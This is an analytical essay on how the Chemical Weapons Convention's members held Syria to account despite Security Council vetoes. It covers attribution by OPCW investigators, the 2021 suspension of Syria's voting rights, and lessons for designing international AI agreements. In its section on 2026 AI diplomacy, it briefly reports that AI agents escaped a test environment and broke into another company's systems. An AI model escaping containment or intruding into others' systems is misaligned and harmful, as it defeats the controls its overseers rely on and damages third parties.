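# Accountability without Security Council enforcement: what the Syrian chemical weapons response suggests for AI agreements

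## The Security Council veto and the problem it poses for AI agreements

The United Nations Security Council can order every state to impose penalties on another state. Any one of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block such an order by voting against it, a power called the veto. In 2013 Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned making, holding and using chemical weapons since 1997, and the Council promised penalties if anyone used such weapons in Syria again. Syria's government then used them repeatedly, and vetoes blocked the penalties.

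Other states and bodies acted instead. Members of the Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, coalitions of states imposed sanctions, the UN General Assembly created a repository of evidence for later trials, and national prosecutors opened cases against Syrian officials. Each measure has a possible counterpart in an AI agreement, meaning an agreement between states that limits or sets conditions on developing or using advanced AI. The two leading states in AI, the United States and China, both hold a veto, so if the penalties in an AI agreement depended on the Security Council, each could block any penalty against itself.

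### How the Council votes and what it can order

The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and ten elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, procedural decisions, such as whether to put an item on the agenda, need nine votes and cannot be vetoed. All other decisions need nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a proposal, but if it votes against, the proposal fails even if the other fourteen members vote in favour.

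The other members cannot override a veto or appeal against it. Since 2022 a standing rule has required the General Assembly to debate each veto, but the debate does not revive the vetoed resolution. Abolishing the veto would require amending the Charter, and under Article 108 no amendment takes effect until all five permanent members ratify it.

A veto most often protects a state from action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic relations, and if those are inadequate it may authorise military action. These orders bind all UN members, who carry them out because the Council has no customs service or army of its own.

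Libya shows the system working. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, recount how in March 1992 the Council ordered all states to impose aviation, arms and diplomatic sanctions after the bombing of two airliners, one of them over Lockerbie. It added a freeze on Libyan state funds in 1993. Libya eventually surrendered the suspects for trial in the Netherlands, and the Council lifted the sanctions in 2003. Hathaway and Shapiro think that sanctions from the injured states alone would have put little pressure on Libya, and that the order to all other states made the difference. The Council could issue that order only because no permanent member voted against it, though China abstained.

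A permanent member can also vote in its own case. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is acting under Chapter VII. The veto can therefore protect an accused permanent member as well as any other state that a permanent member chooses to protect. Syria needed a permanent member to veto action on its behalf, but the United States or China could do so itself if accused of violating an AI agreement.

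### The Convention's own organs and penalties

The Convention has 193 member states and its own treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. The OPCW has three organs. Every member state has a seat and one vote in the Conference. The Executive Council has 41 members, elected by region for two-year terms. It handles compliance between sessions of the Conference and recommends how to respond to a breach. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors and runs verification.

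No state has a veto in any OPCW body. On matters of substance, the Conference first seeks consensus. If 24 hours of further effort fail, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so if 100 states vote yes or no, 67 yes votes are enough. The Executive Council has a higher threshold of two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A state that wants to protect an ally there needs thirteen other members to withhold their support, whereas Russia could block Security Council action by itself.

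The penalties are in Article XII. Its opening paragraph, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, gives the Conference the duty to take "the necessary measures" to ensure compliance. The article then provides a ladder:

1. The Executive Council asks the member to put the problem right within a set time.
2. If the member fails to do so, the Conference may restrict or suspend its rights and privileges under the Convention, on the Executive Council's recommendation, until the member complies.
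3. If a banned activity could seriously damage the Convention's object and purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the member states.
4. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must bring the matter to the attention of the General Assembly and the Security Council.

*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this framework sophisticated and finds a clear division of work between the organs. Its penalties are rather mild, however. The Convention rules out expulsion, so a suspended member stays a member and keeps all its obligations. The OPCW can only recommend collective measures, which any state may ignore, and it has no police or court. The last step is referral to the Security Council, the only body in the framework that can order sanctions and the only one where a single permanent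 member can block them.

### Enforcement without police

Hathaway and Shapiro of Yale argue that law needs neither physical force nor enforcement by the legal system's own officials. They wrote their paper against the conclusion one could draw here, that the Convention has no real enforcement, and against the older claim that international law is not law because nobody enforces it. They trace the older claim to a picture of law drawn from the modern state, where such officials enforce the rules and can use physical force to do it. In medieval Iceland, the assembly could declare a man an outlaw, but it had no officers to act on the judgment, so private individuals carried it out. The medieval Church excommunicated people, which denied them the sacraments without violence.

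Hathaway and Shapiro call this kind of enforcement outcasting, which they define as "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". A treaty body can do it internally. If a member of the World Health Organization does not pay its dues, the organisation's assembly may suspend the member's vote and the services it receives. The state remains a member and still owes the money. Outcasting can also be external, with other states withholding the benefits. If the World Trade Organization finds that a member has broken trade rules and the member does not comply, the state that complained may retaliate with trade restrictions up to an approved amount.

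Regimes of external outcasting differ in two ways that matter for Syria. A regime may require states to take part, as Chapter VII sanctions do, or merely permit them to. It may also let states act on their own judgment, or require an authoritative body to find a violation first. Hathaway and Shapiro observe that regimes almost always require such a finding when they involve third parties, meaning states that the breach did not directly harm. Without one, states could withdraw cooperation from one another on mere accusation, and the treaty could unravel. Outcasting over chemical weapons therefore depends heavily on attribution, an official finding of who committed a breach. If inspectors may report only that someone used chlorine, their report does not identify a state to outcast.

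Article XII fits the scheme closely. Suspension is internal outcasting, and the collective measures of the third step are external outcasting that states may join or not. The sanctions that coalitions placed on Syria are also external outcasting, although the states imposed them on their own authority. National prosecutions fit less well. A court that jails a convicted officer uses physical force, so it resembles outcasting only in that somebody outside the treaty body does the enforcing. The evidence repository punishes no one, and its value depends on the courts that use its evidence. None of the four measures needs a Security Council resolution.

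Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting works only if the target wants the benefits that others can withhold, and that it favours powerful states over weak ones. For AI, the obvious benefit to withhold is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it is well placed to outcast other states, which would find it much harder to outcast the United States.

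### Where AI diplomacy stood in November 2026

No binding agreement between states limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. The Council of Europe's convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the treaties that would impose limits are only drafts by researchers and campaigners. No state can yet be found in breach of such limits or suspended from an agreement that sets them, so the Syrian record can inform only the design of a future agreement.

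Most of the talks on AI have not yet turned to designing agreements. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) reviewed the diplomacy of 2025 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* and found that many discussions were still exploratory, with states settling terms and listing concerns. Talks on autonomous weapons are the most advanced, after more than ten years of discussion. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument on these weapons, while others replied that existing law was enough. The expert group responsible works by consensus, so any participating state can block an outcome, whereas only the five permanent members have a veto in the Security Council.

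The Security Council discussed the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, in a session that France convened. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on that subject. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a human had done them.

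Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted states to test models against shared standards, verify compliance more strictly, report serious incidents internationally and agree that nobody may use AI to make biological weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. None of the requests in that account addressed what should happen to a state that broke such an agreement.

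The permanent members disagreed about whether AI should be under international control at all. The British and French foreign ministers supported public control of the technology, and France's also called for an international framework to regulate it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". He urged each country to regulate for itself. The United States, which holds a veto, had thus opposed international control before anyone had drafted a text to vote on. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*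 (2026) reported that President Trump repeated the position in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where President Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that when Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides were still establishing that channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying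 he also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government had explained how it would work. Other states have very little to hold either party to when an agreement is only oral and has no inspector.

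On 16 November, days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reported that the US and its partners in Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, promised stronger safeguards against illicit transfers of sensitive AI technology. These controls use the tools of outcasting, but they do not enforce an agreed rule, and Bessent presented the American lead in AI as something to defend. There is no treaty that China could comply with to regain access.

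The remaining instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, binds no state. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the four layers of oversight that the companies accepted: internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The commitments are voluntary, but the analysis notes that a company that broke its public promises might still face an action for deceptive practices, or a securities case if it had misled investors. Those are remedies in American courts against American companies, and no other government can invoke them. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate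 the government's dealings with the companies, but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that, as of 7 November, the accord still imposed no enforceable federal requirements.

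## How attribution moved from the Security Council to the chemical weapons body

On 21 August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. A UN mission reported on 16 September that chemical weapons had been used against civilians, including children, "on a relatively large scale", but its mandate did not include identifying who had fired them. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, said all the clues pointed to the Syrian government. On 14 September, two days before the report, the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Syria submitted its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day, and the convention took effect for Syria a month later.

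### Resolution 2118 and its promise

The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118 on 27 September 2013. It forbade Syria to use, make or keep chemical weapons, ordered it to let inspectors into any site, and endorsed an OPCW timetable for eliminating the programme by mid-2014. In paragraph 21 the Council decided to impose measures under Chapter VII "in the event of non-compliance", which included any use of chemical weapons by anyone in Syria.

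The Council did not specify the measures, a deadline for imposing them or a procedure for establishing non-compliance. It would therefore need a second resolution to impose them, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Ministers disagreed that evening about what they had adopted. Fabius said the Council would judge Syria's conduct and impose measures if necessary. According to the UN (2013) record of the meeting, Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, stressed that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII and had authorised no coercion. He added that violations must be "100 per cent proven". Because Russia had a veto, it could in practice decide for itself whether the proof was good enough.

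The first veto of an accountability measure came before the Council had an official finding on who was using the weapons. Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could investigate crimes there only if the Council referred the situation to it. France drafted a referral covering the whole conflict, and Security Council Report's *S/2014/348* lists 65 states as co-sponsors. Russia and China vetoed it on 22 May 2014, while the other thirteen members voted in favour, according to the UN's *Referral of Syria to International Criminal Court Fails* (2014).

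### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

Reports of chlorine attacks on Syrian villages continued through 2014. Chlorine has lawful industrial uses, but the Convention bans its use as a weapon. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission found "with a high degree of confidence" that attackers had used chlorine in three villages between April and August 2014. The mission could determine whether an attack had taken place but had no mandate to say who was responsible.

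In August 2015 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235 to fill that gap. The resolution created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the people, groups or governments involved in chemical attacks (UN, 2015). Russia voted for it, and its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Mechanism would help to answer the open question of who had used the weapons. The Mechanism could investigate only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or considered likely. Its mandate lasted one year, and only the Council could extend it.

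By October 2016 the Mechanism had found Syria's armed forces responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. On 26 October 2017 it found Syria responsible for the sarin attack of 4 April 2017 on the town of Khan Shaykhun. That finding came less than seven months after the attack, a shorter delay than for any later finding about Syria. The Mechanism also attributed two attacks to the Islamic State group (ISIL).

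### The vetoes of 2017

The 2016 findings gave the Council what it needed to keep its promise in resolution 2118. Britain, France and the United States drafted sanctions under Chapter VII against 21 Syrian individuals, companies and organisations. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes Undermine Accountability for Chemical Weapons Use in Syria* (2017) reports that the draft also included an embargo on arms sales and on chemicals intended as weapons. The New Arab reported that the draft would also have required all states to stop supplying helicopters to the Syrian government, because investigators had found that helicopters were used in the attacks.

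The UN record of 28 February 2017 shows nine votes in favour of the draft sanctions resolution on Syria, the minimum for adoption, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia's deputy ambassador argued that sanctions would undermine the peace talks, according to *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Syria sanctions*. China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, said it was too early to reach a conclusion because investigations were continuing. The Mechanism had already reached its findings on the three attacks that prompted the draft, though investigations of other attacks were continuing.

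Russia then vetoed a one-year renewal of the Mechanism's mandate, which was due to expire on 17 November 2017. The United States had put the renewal to the vote on 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report. Russia wanted to read the report first and proposed adjourning until 7 November. According to the UN record, the Council rejected the adjournment, with 4 votes in favour, 8 against and 3 abstentions. Britain's ambassador objected that tying the investigators' mandate to the content of their report would politicise their work.

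On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American draft. Bolivia put Russia's own draft to the vote, and it received only four votes. According to the UN record, the Russian draft criticised the Mechanism for not visiting attack sites and for gaps in the chain of custody, the record of who has held each piece of evidence. It would have sent investigators to Khan Shaykhun and the Shayrat airbase. Egypt also wanted site visits and abstained on the American draft. Ethiopia voted for it despite doubts about the Khan Shaykhun findings.

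Japan tried to meet those concerns the next day with a draft that would have extended the mandate by 30 days and asked the UN Secretary-General for proposals on the Mechanism's structure and methods. Egypt and Kazakhstan voted for it, but Russia vetoed it, insisting that the Council correct the flaws before any extension. The mandate was due to expire at midnight (UN, 2017). Russia's objections to the Mechanism's methods hardly explain this veto, since the draft would have started a review of those methods.

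| Date | Text blocked | For / against / abstaining | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2014 | Referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13 / 2 / 0 | Russia, China |
| 28 February 2017 | Chapter VII sanctions over chemical attacks | 9 / 3 / 3 | Russia, China |
| 24 October 2017 | One-year renewal of the Mechanism | 11 / 2 / 2 | Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | One-year renewal, revised draft | 11 / 2 / 2 | Russia |
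| 17 November 2017 | 30-day extension | 12 / 2 / 1 | Russia |

Even a temporary lapse could damage the Mechanism's work. Uruguay's ambassador recalled that in 2016 it had taken six months to resume after a late renewal, and that many experienced staff had left. When the Mechanism closed in 2017, Sweden counted about 60 alleged chemical attacks still awaiting investigation.

### The OPCW vote of June 2018

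In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a replacement body. Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto, and obtained a special session of its Conference. On 27 June, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Technical Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed a two-thirds majority, which was 71 of the 106 votes cast.

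The new mandate covered attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or considered likely and that the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not reported on. The Secretariat was to send its findings to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and to share its evidence with the General Assembly's repository. The Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019.

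Russia argued that the Convention gave the Secretariat no power to identify perpetrators, that only an amendment could grant that power, and that attribution belonged to the Security Council. It also complained that the OPCW was abandoning its custom of deciding by consensus. According to the UN's *Syria Must Declare All Chemical Warfare Agents Produced at Former Production Facility*, Russia's representative called the team illegitimate in 2021 and warned that "any other State could end up in Syria's position". India, which is not usually counted among Syria's defenders, said at the same meeting that investigations must respect the Convention's balance of powers and that the team's second report fell short.

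The Conference based its decision on Article VIII of the Convention, under which it oversees implementation, reviews compliance and acts to promote the treaty's object and purpose. Supporters could also cite the Convention's Verification Annex, which already requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any information that might identify the weapon's origin. The Convention expressly allows a vote when consensus fails.

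Russia is right that no article of the Convention expressly creates a team to identify perpetrators. Its claim that only the Security Council may identify them is weaker, because the UN Charter gives the Council authority to act against threats to peace but does not forbid other bodies to establish facts. The team's limited powers also help the supporters' case. In its fifth report, OPCW (2026) says that the team can neither assign criminal responsibility nor make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. The team reports who carried out an attack, and the member states decide whether the attack was a breach and how to respond.

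### How the team works

The team asks governments for information, interviews witnesses, has laboratories analyse samples, and compares satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. It cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Until December 2024 Syria refused to let it into the country.

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe that a person, group or government was involved, based on a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard. It is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction, so a prosecutor could not rely on the team's report alone.

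The team reached a finding about an attack on Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama, without visiting the site. On 1 October 2016 a chlorine cylinder landed near the town's hospital, which was in a cave system. The Fact-Finding Mission obtained the cylinder in April 2017 and kept it on OPCW premises. The team later collected 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files, and consulted nine outside experts.

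Investigators also tested the Syrian government's suggestion that its opponents had staged such attacks. In one version, the opponents placed a cylinder from an earlier strike at the scene and released a chemical there, so the victims' symptoms were real. In another, they used an empty commercial cylinder and people who pretended to be ill. The team compared these two scenarios with delivery from the air and delivery by other means. Laboratories examined corrosion inside the cylinder and the loss of zinc from its brass valve, which can indicate exposure to chlorine. A ballistics expert assessed how the cylinder could have reached the site, and the team simulated more than 40,000 trajectories.

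The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more. The helicopter was operating under the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. The published report identifies the unit but blacks out its commander's name.

Assad's fall in December 2024 allowed a member of the team to enter Syria for the first time, in February 2025. That September, the new government handed over official documents about the attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. Security and logistical problems still kept investigators away from Kafr Zeita. The experts they consulted thought a visit nine years after the attack would add little.

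Russia was not persuaded. A year after Assad's fall, its representative again accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence and relying on false witnesses, according to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. At the same meeting, Syria's new representative said that chemical weapons had been widely used against civilians under Assad. His government has its own reasons to blame its predecessor, but Russia can no longer cite a Syrian denial to support its position.

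### Five reports and their delays

The team had published five reports by January 2026, covering seven attacks. The table shows the time from each attack to the report on it, in completed years and months.

| Place and date of attack | Report | Lag | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 3 years | Syrian air force: sarin twice, chlorine once |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months | Syrian air force: chlorine, 12 people affected |
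| Douma, 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months | Syrian air force: chlorine, 43 people killed |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months | ISIL: sulfur mustard |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months | Syrian air force: chlorine, 35 named people injured |

Together, the Mechanism and the team have attributed ten attacks to Assad's government and three to ISIL. The ISIL findings weaken Russia's charge that the investigators set out only to blame Syria, though they do not prove each finding against Syria is correct.

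Syria's refusal of access accounts for only part of the delays. After the Kafr Zeita attack, the Fact-Finding Mission took more than five years to publish its conclusion, although it had held the cylinder since April 2017. Another two years passed before the team opened its investigation, which took 22 months. The order of cases also contributed, since the team took up the two oldest attacks last.

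The reports carried no automatic penalty. After the first, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias said further action was up to the organisation, the UN Secretary-General and the international community, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Regime Responsible for Chemical Attacks, Finds Watchdog*. A year later, the Conference cited that report when it suspended Syria's voting rights (OPCW, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2021). Syria dismissed the second report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

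### Who could declare a breach of an AI agreement

An AI agreement could copy the OPCW's division of work, in which investigators establish the facts and member states vote on whether those facts amount to a breach. Governments may accept inspectors more readily if the inspectors cannot impose penalties. But a well-supported finding may have no effect if too few members are willing to act on it.

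The voting rule matters more in a small agreement than in the OPCW. Three of six members could block a two-thirds majority. If the United States and China were the only members, either could block a finding against itself, and excluding the accused from the vote would leave the decision to its rival. A bilateral agreement would therefore need an outside panel to make the finding, or each side would have to rely on its own judgement.

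The investigators' mandate should also continue unless members vote to end it. Russia was able to close the Joint Investigative Mechanism by blocking its renewal. The team at the OPCW has no yearly expiry date, so its opponents would need a two-thirds majority to revoke its mandate. They could also cut off its funding by blocking the OPCW's budget, but that would take more than a third of the votes cast. An AI agreement could protect its investigators further by funding them for several years at a time.

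The safest course is to write the attribution mandate into the treaty before anyone is accused. Syria had been a member of the Convention for about six and a half years when the OPCW team published its first finding. The team's mandate came from a vote held after the attacks, which let Russia call the team illegitimate, and it covered only certain attacks in Syria. A mandate in the original text would have avoided much of that dispute and allowed the OPCW to recruit investigators in advance.

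However, an explicit mandate might keep important states out. The United States already rejects international control of advanced AI, and neither it nor China is likely to welcome a body that could publicly accuse it. If negotiators cannot get the mandate, they should at least secure a general power to ensure compliance and voting rules that give no state a veto. Those were enough for the OPCW's members to act against Syria in 2018, but fewer states might vote to investigate the United States or China.

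If the accused state kept investigators out, they would probably have less evidence of an AI breach than of a chemical attack. A chemical attack leaves wounded people, contaminated soil and pieces of the weapon, and some of this evidence can be taken across a border. A company that trained a forbidden model might leave nothing visible outside its data centre. Investigators would have to rely on chip sales, electricity use and staff willing to talk, unless the treaty gave them access to the computers and their records.

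Investigations under an AI agreement would also have to move much faster. A finding nine years after a chemical attack can still help a prosecutor, but an AI developer would have replaced the forbidden model many times by then. The Security Council gave the Joint Investigative Mechanism 90 days from the start of full operations to deliver its first report. An AI agreement could set a similar limit for each investigation and require the member states to meet when it expired, even if the accused state had refused to let the investigators in.

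## Suspending Syria's voting rights, 2021 to 2026

The first report from the OPCW's investigators gave the member states an official finding to act on. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote, the first time it had done this to any member since the OPCW began work in 1997. Syria regained its rights on 9 July 2026, after Assad had fallen and the members had relaxed their conditions for its return.

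### From the attacks to the vote

The case for suspension rested on the three attacks on Ltamenah, a town in Hama province, that the investigators had attributed to the Syrian air force. In its decision, the OPCW Conference recorded that a Syrian Su-22 aircraft from Shayrat airbase dropped a sarin bomb there on 24 March 2017, affecting at least 16 people. The next afternoon a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the town's hospital, affecting at least 30. On 30 March a second sarin bomb affected at least 60.

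On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council took the first step in Article XII and gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

1. Declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah.
2. Declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and the sites for making them.
3. Resolve every outstanding issue about the declaration of its weapons programme, which it had first submitted after joining the Convention.

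After the attacks, Syria could still disclose what it had hidden. It was supposed to have given up its whole arsenal by mid-2014, so the sarin its aircraft dropped in 2017 must have come from stocks or facilities it had not declared or had not destroyed. The Conference later adopted this reasoning, holding that the attacks showed "by direct implication" that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

The deadline expired on 7 October. The Council had told the Director-General, Fernando Arias, to report within 100 days of the request, and on 14 October he reported that Syria had completed none of the measures. The Council had already decided that if he reported failure, it would recommend action to the Conference, so Syria's supporters had no chance to reopen the question in the Council after the deadline.

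| Date | Step | Time since the last attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2017 | Last of the three attacks | – |
| 8 April 2020 | Investigators attribute the attacks | 3 years |
| 9 July 2020 | Executive Council sets a 90-day deadline | 3 years 3 months |
| 14 October 2020 | Director-General reports failure | 3 years 6 months |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference suspends Syria's rights | 4 years |

Attribution took three of the four years, and the suspension procedure took just over one. The members could have started the procedure sooner. In November 2016 the Executive Council considered the Joint Investigative Mechanism's findings against Syria, but it put the Syrian programme on the agenda of all its future regular sessions instead of starting the procedure.

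France led the proposal to suspend Syria, with the support of 46 member states. Negotiations on a consensus text failed, so the Conference voted. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Abstentions did not count towards the two-thirds threshold, so the motion needed 68 of 102 votes and received 87, or 85 per cent. If abstentions had counted, the votes in favour would have been 64 per cent of the total, and the motion would have failed by four votes.

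Another 57 members did not vote, so fewer than half of the Convention's 193 members supported the suspension. Some governments were willing to make a demand of Syria but not to punish it for refusing. *OPCW Member States Hold Syria Accountable for Chemical Weapons Use* (2021), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that Mexico and Cameroon voted for the July request but abstained on the suspension. India and the United Arab Emirates abstained both times. However, 15 members voted against the suspension, down from 24 against the attribution mandate in 2018.

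### What Syria lost

The Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in either body or their subsidiaries. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that Syria kept its membership and its duties, and that its delegates could still attend meetings and submit documents. Syria also kept the right, which every member has, to ask the others for help if it is attacked with chemical weapons.

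The penalty was close to symbolic. Syria lost one vote out of 193 in an assembly that had just outvoted it by a wide margin. The suspension did not affect its trade, finances or armed forces. Joanna Roper, the British ambassador to the OPCW, defended the decision as "a measured response", and FDD called it appropriate, overdue and only a first step. Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, said that Western governments were really seeking regime change. The penalty does not fit that charge well, since losing a vote at the OPCW is unlikely to bring down a government.

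Syria did not become more cooperative after the suspension. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (September 2021), an article on the Arab affairs website Al-Bab, reported that the government was obstructing the OPCW in several ways. Syria had by then amended its original declaration 17 times, usually after inspectors had discovered something, and 20 issues were still open. One concerned an underground site, formerly used for weapons production, that Syria said Israeli missiles had hit in June. It is hard to tell whether the suspension provoked this behaviour, because Syria had already obstructed inspectors for years.

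The evidence on deterrence is no better. The latest attack that OPCW investigators have attributed to Assad's government took place in April 2018, three years before the suspension, so the absence of later findings cannot show that the loss of voting rights restrained anyone.

The decision showed that members could use the Convention's penalty even though Russia and China, two permanent members of the Security Council, voted against it. Quinn and Masterson considered the vote a historic step towards restoring the norm against chemical weapons. That is a fair description of its effect on the treaty. If members had still not used the penalty after 24 years and repeated sarin attacks, it would not have deterred later violators. But the suspension failed to change Syria's conduct while Assad was in power.

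### What inspectors found after Assad

Syria had completed none of the three measures when an armed offensive toppled Assad's government on 8 December 2024. By October 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times and inspectors had raised 26 issues with it, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights organisation. Nothing suggests that the suspension contributed to Assad's defeat.

Arias visited Damascus on 8 February 2025, and the new government promised full cooperation. Inspectors began visiting sites the following month. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations, but the Secretariat had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 locations, collected 19 samples and repeatedly interviewed former weapons experts. Samples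 from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

Even a willing government struggled to secure what was left of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. China's representative later told the Security Council that somebody had destroyed suspected chemical cylinders without authorisation, apparently in the same incident. In March 2026 the OPCW had to withdraw its staff from Syria because of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which had begun in late February.

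The inspectors were back by early May, and that month they made their largest discovery. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reported that Syrian teams working with them had located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs. They also found ingredients for sarin, equipment for mixing and storing it, and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used to make sarin. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah in March 2017, and the rockets were of the type that struck Ghouta in 2013.

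The find bears out the inference behind the Council's 2020 request. Syria had kept undeclared munitions of the type used at Ltamenah, and its former government could have declared them within the 90-day deadline. They stayed hidden through more than three and a half years of suspension under Assad. Inspectors found them about 14 months after starting site visits with the new government's help.

On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had confirmed the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria. The bombs were in category three, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) describes as unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemicals.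 Their destruction was useful, but it did not account for the chemical agents that Syria may have made and never declared.

### A new condition for return

The Conference had specified in 2021 that it would restore Syria's rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the measures in the 2020 request. Those measures included resolving every issue about the declaration, however old or badly documented.

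The members changed this condition in two steps. On 8 October 2025, in OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Executive Council praised the new government for giving inspectors unfettered access and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension if Syria continued to make progress. On 28 November the Conference adopted OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which allowed the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made" and set no minimum for that progress. This moved the choice from the Conference, which has 193 members, to the Council, which has 41. Both decisions state that they create no precedent.

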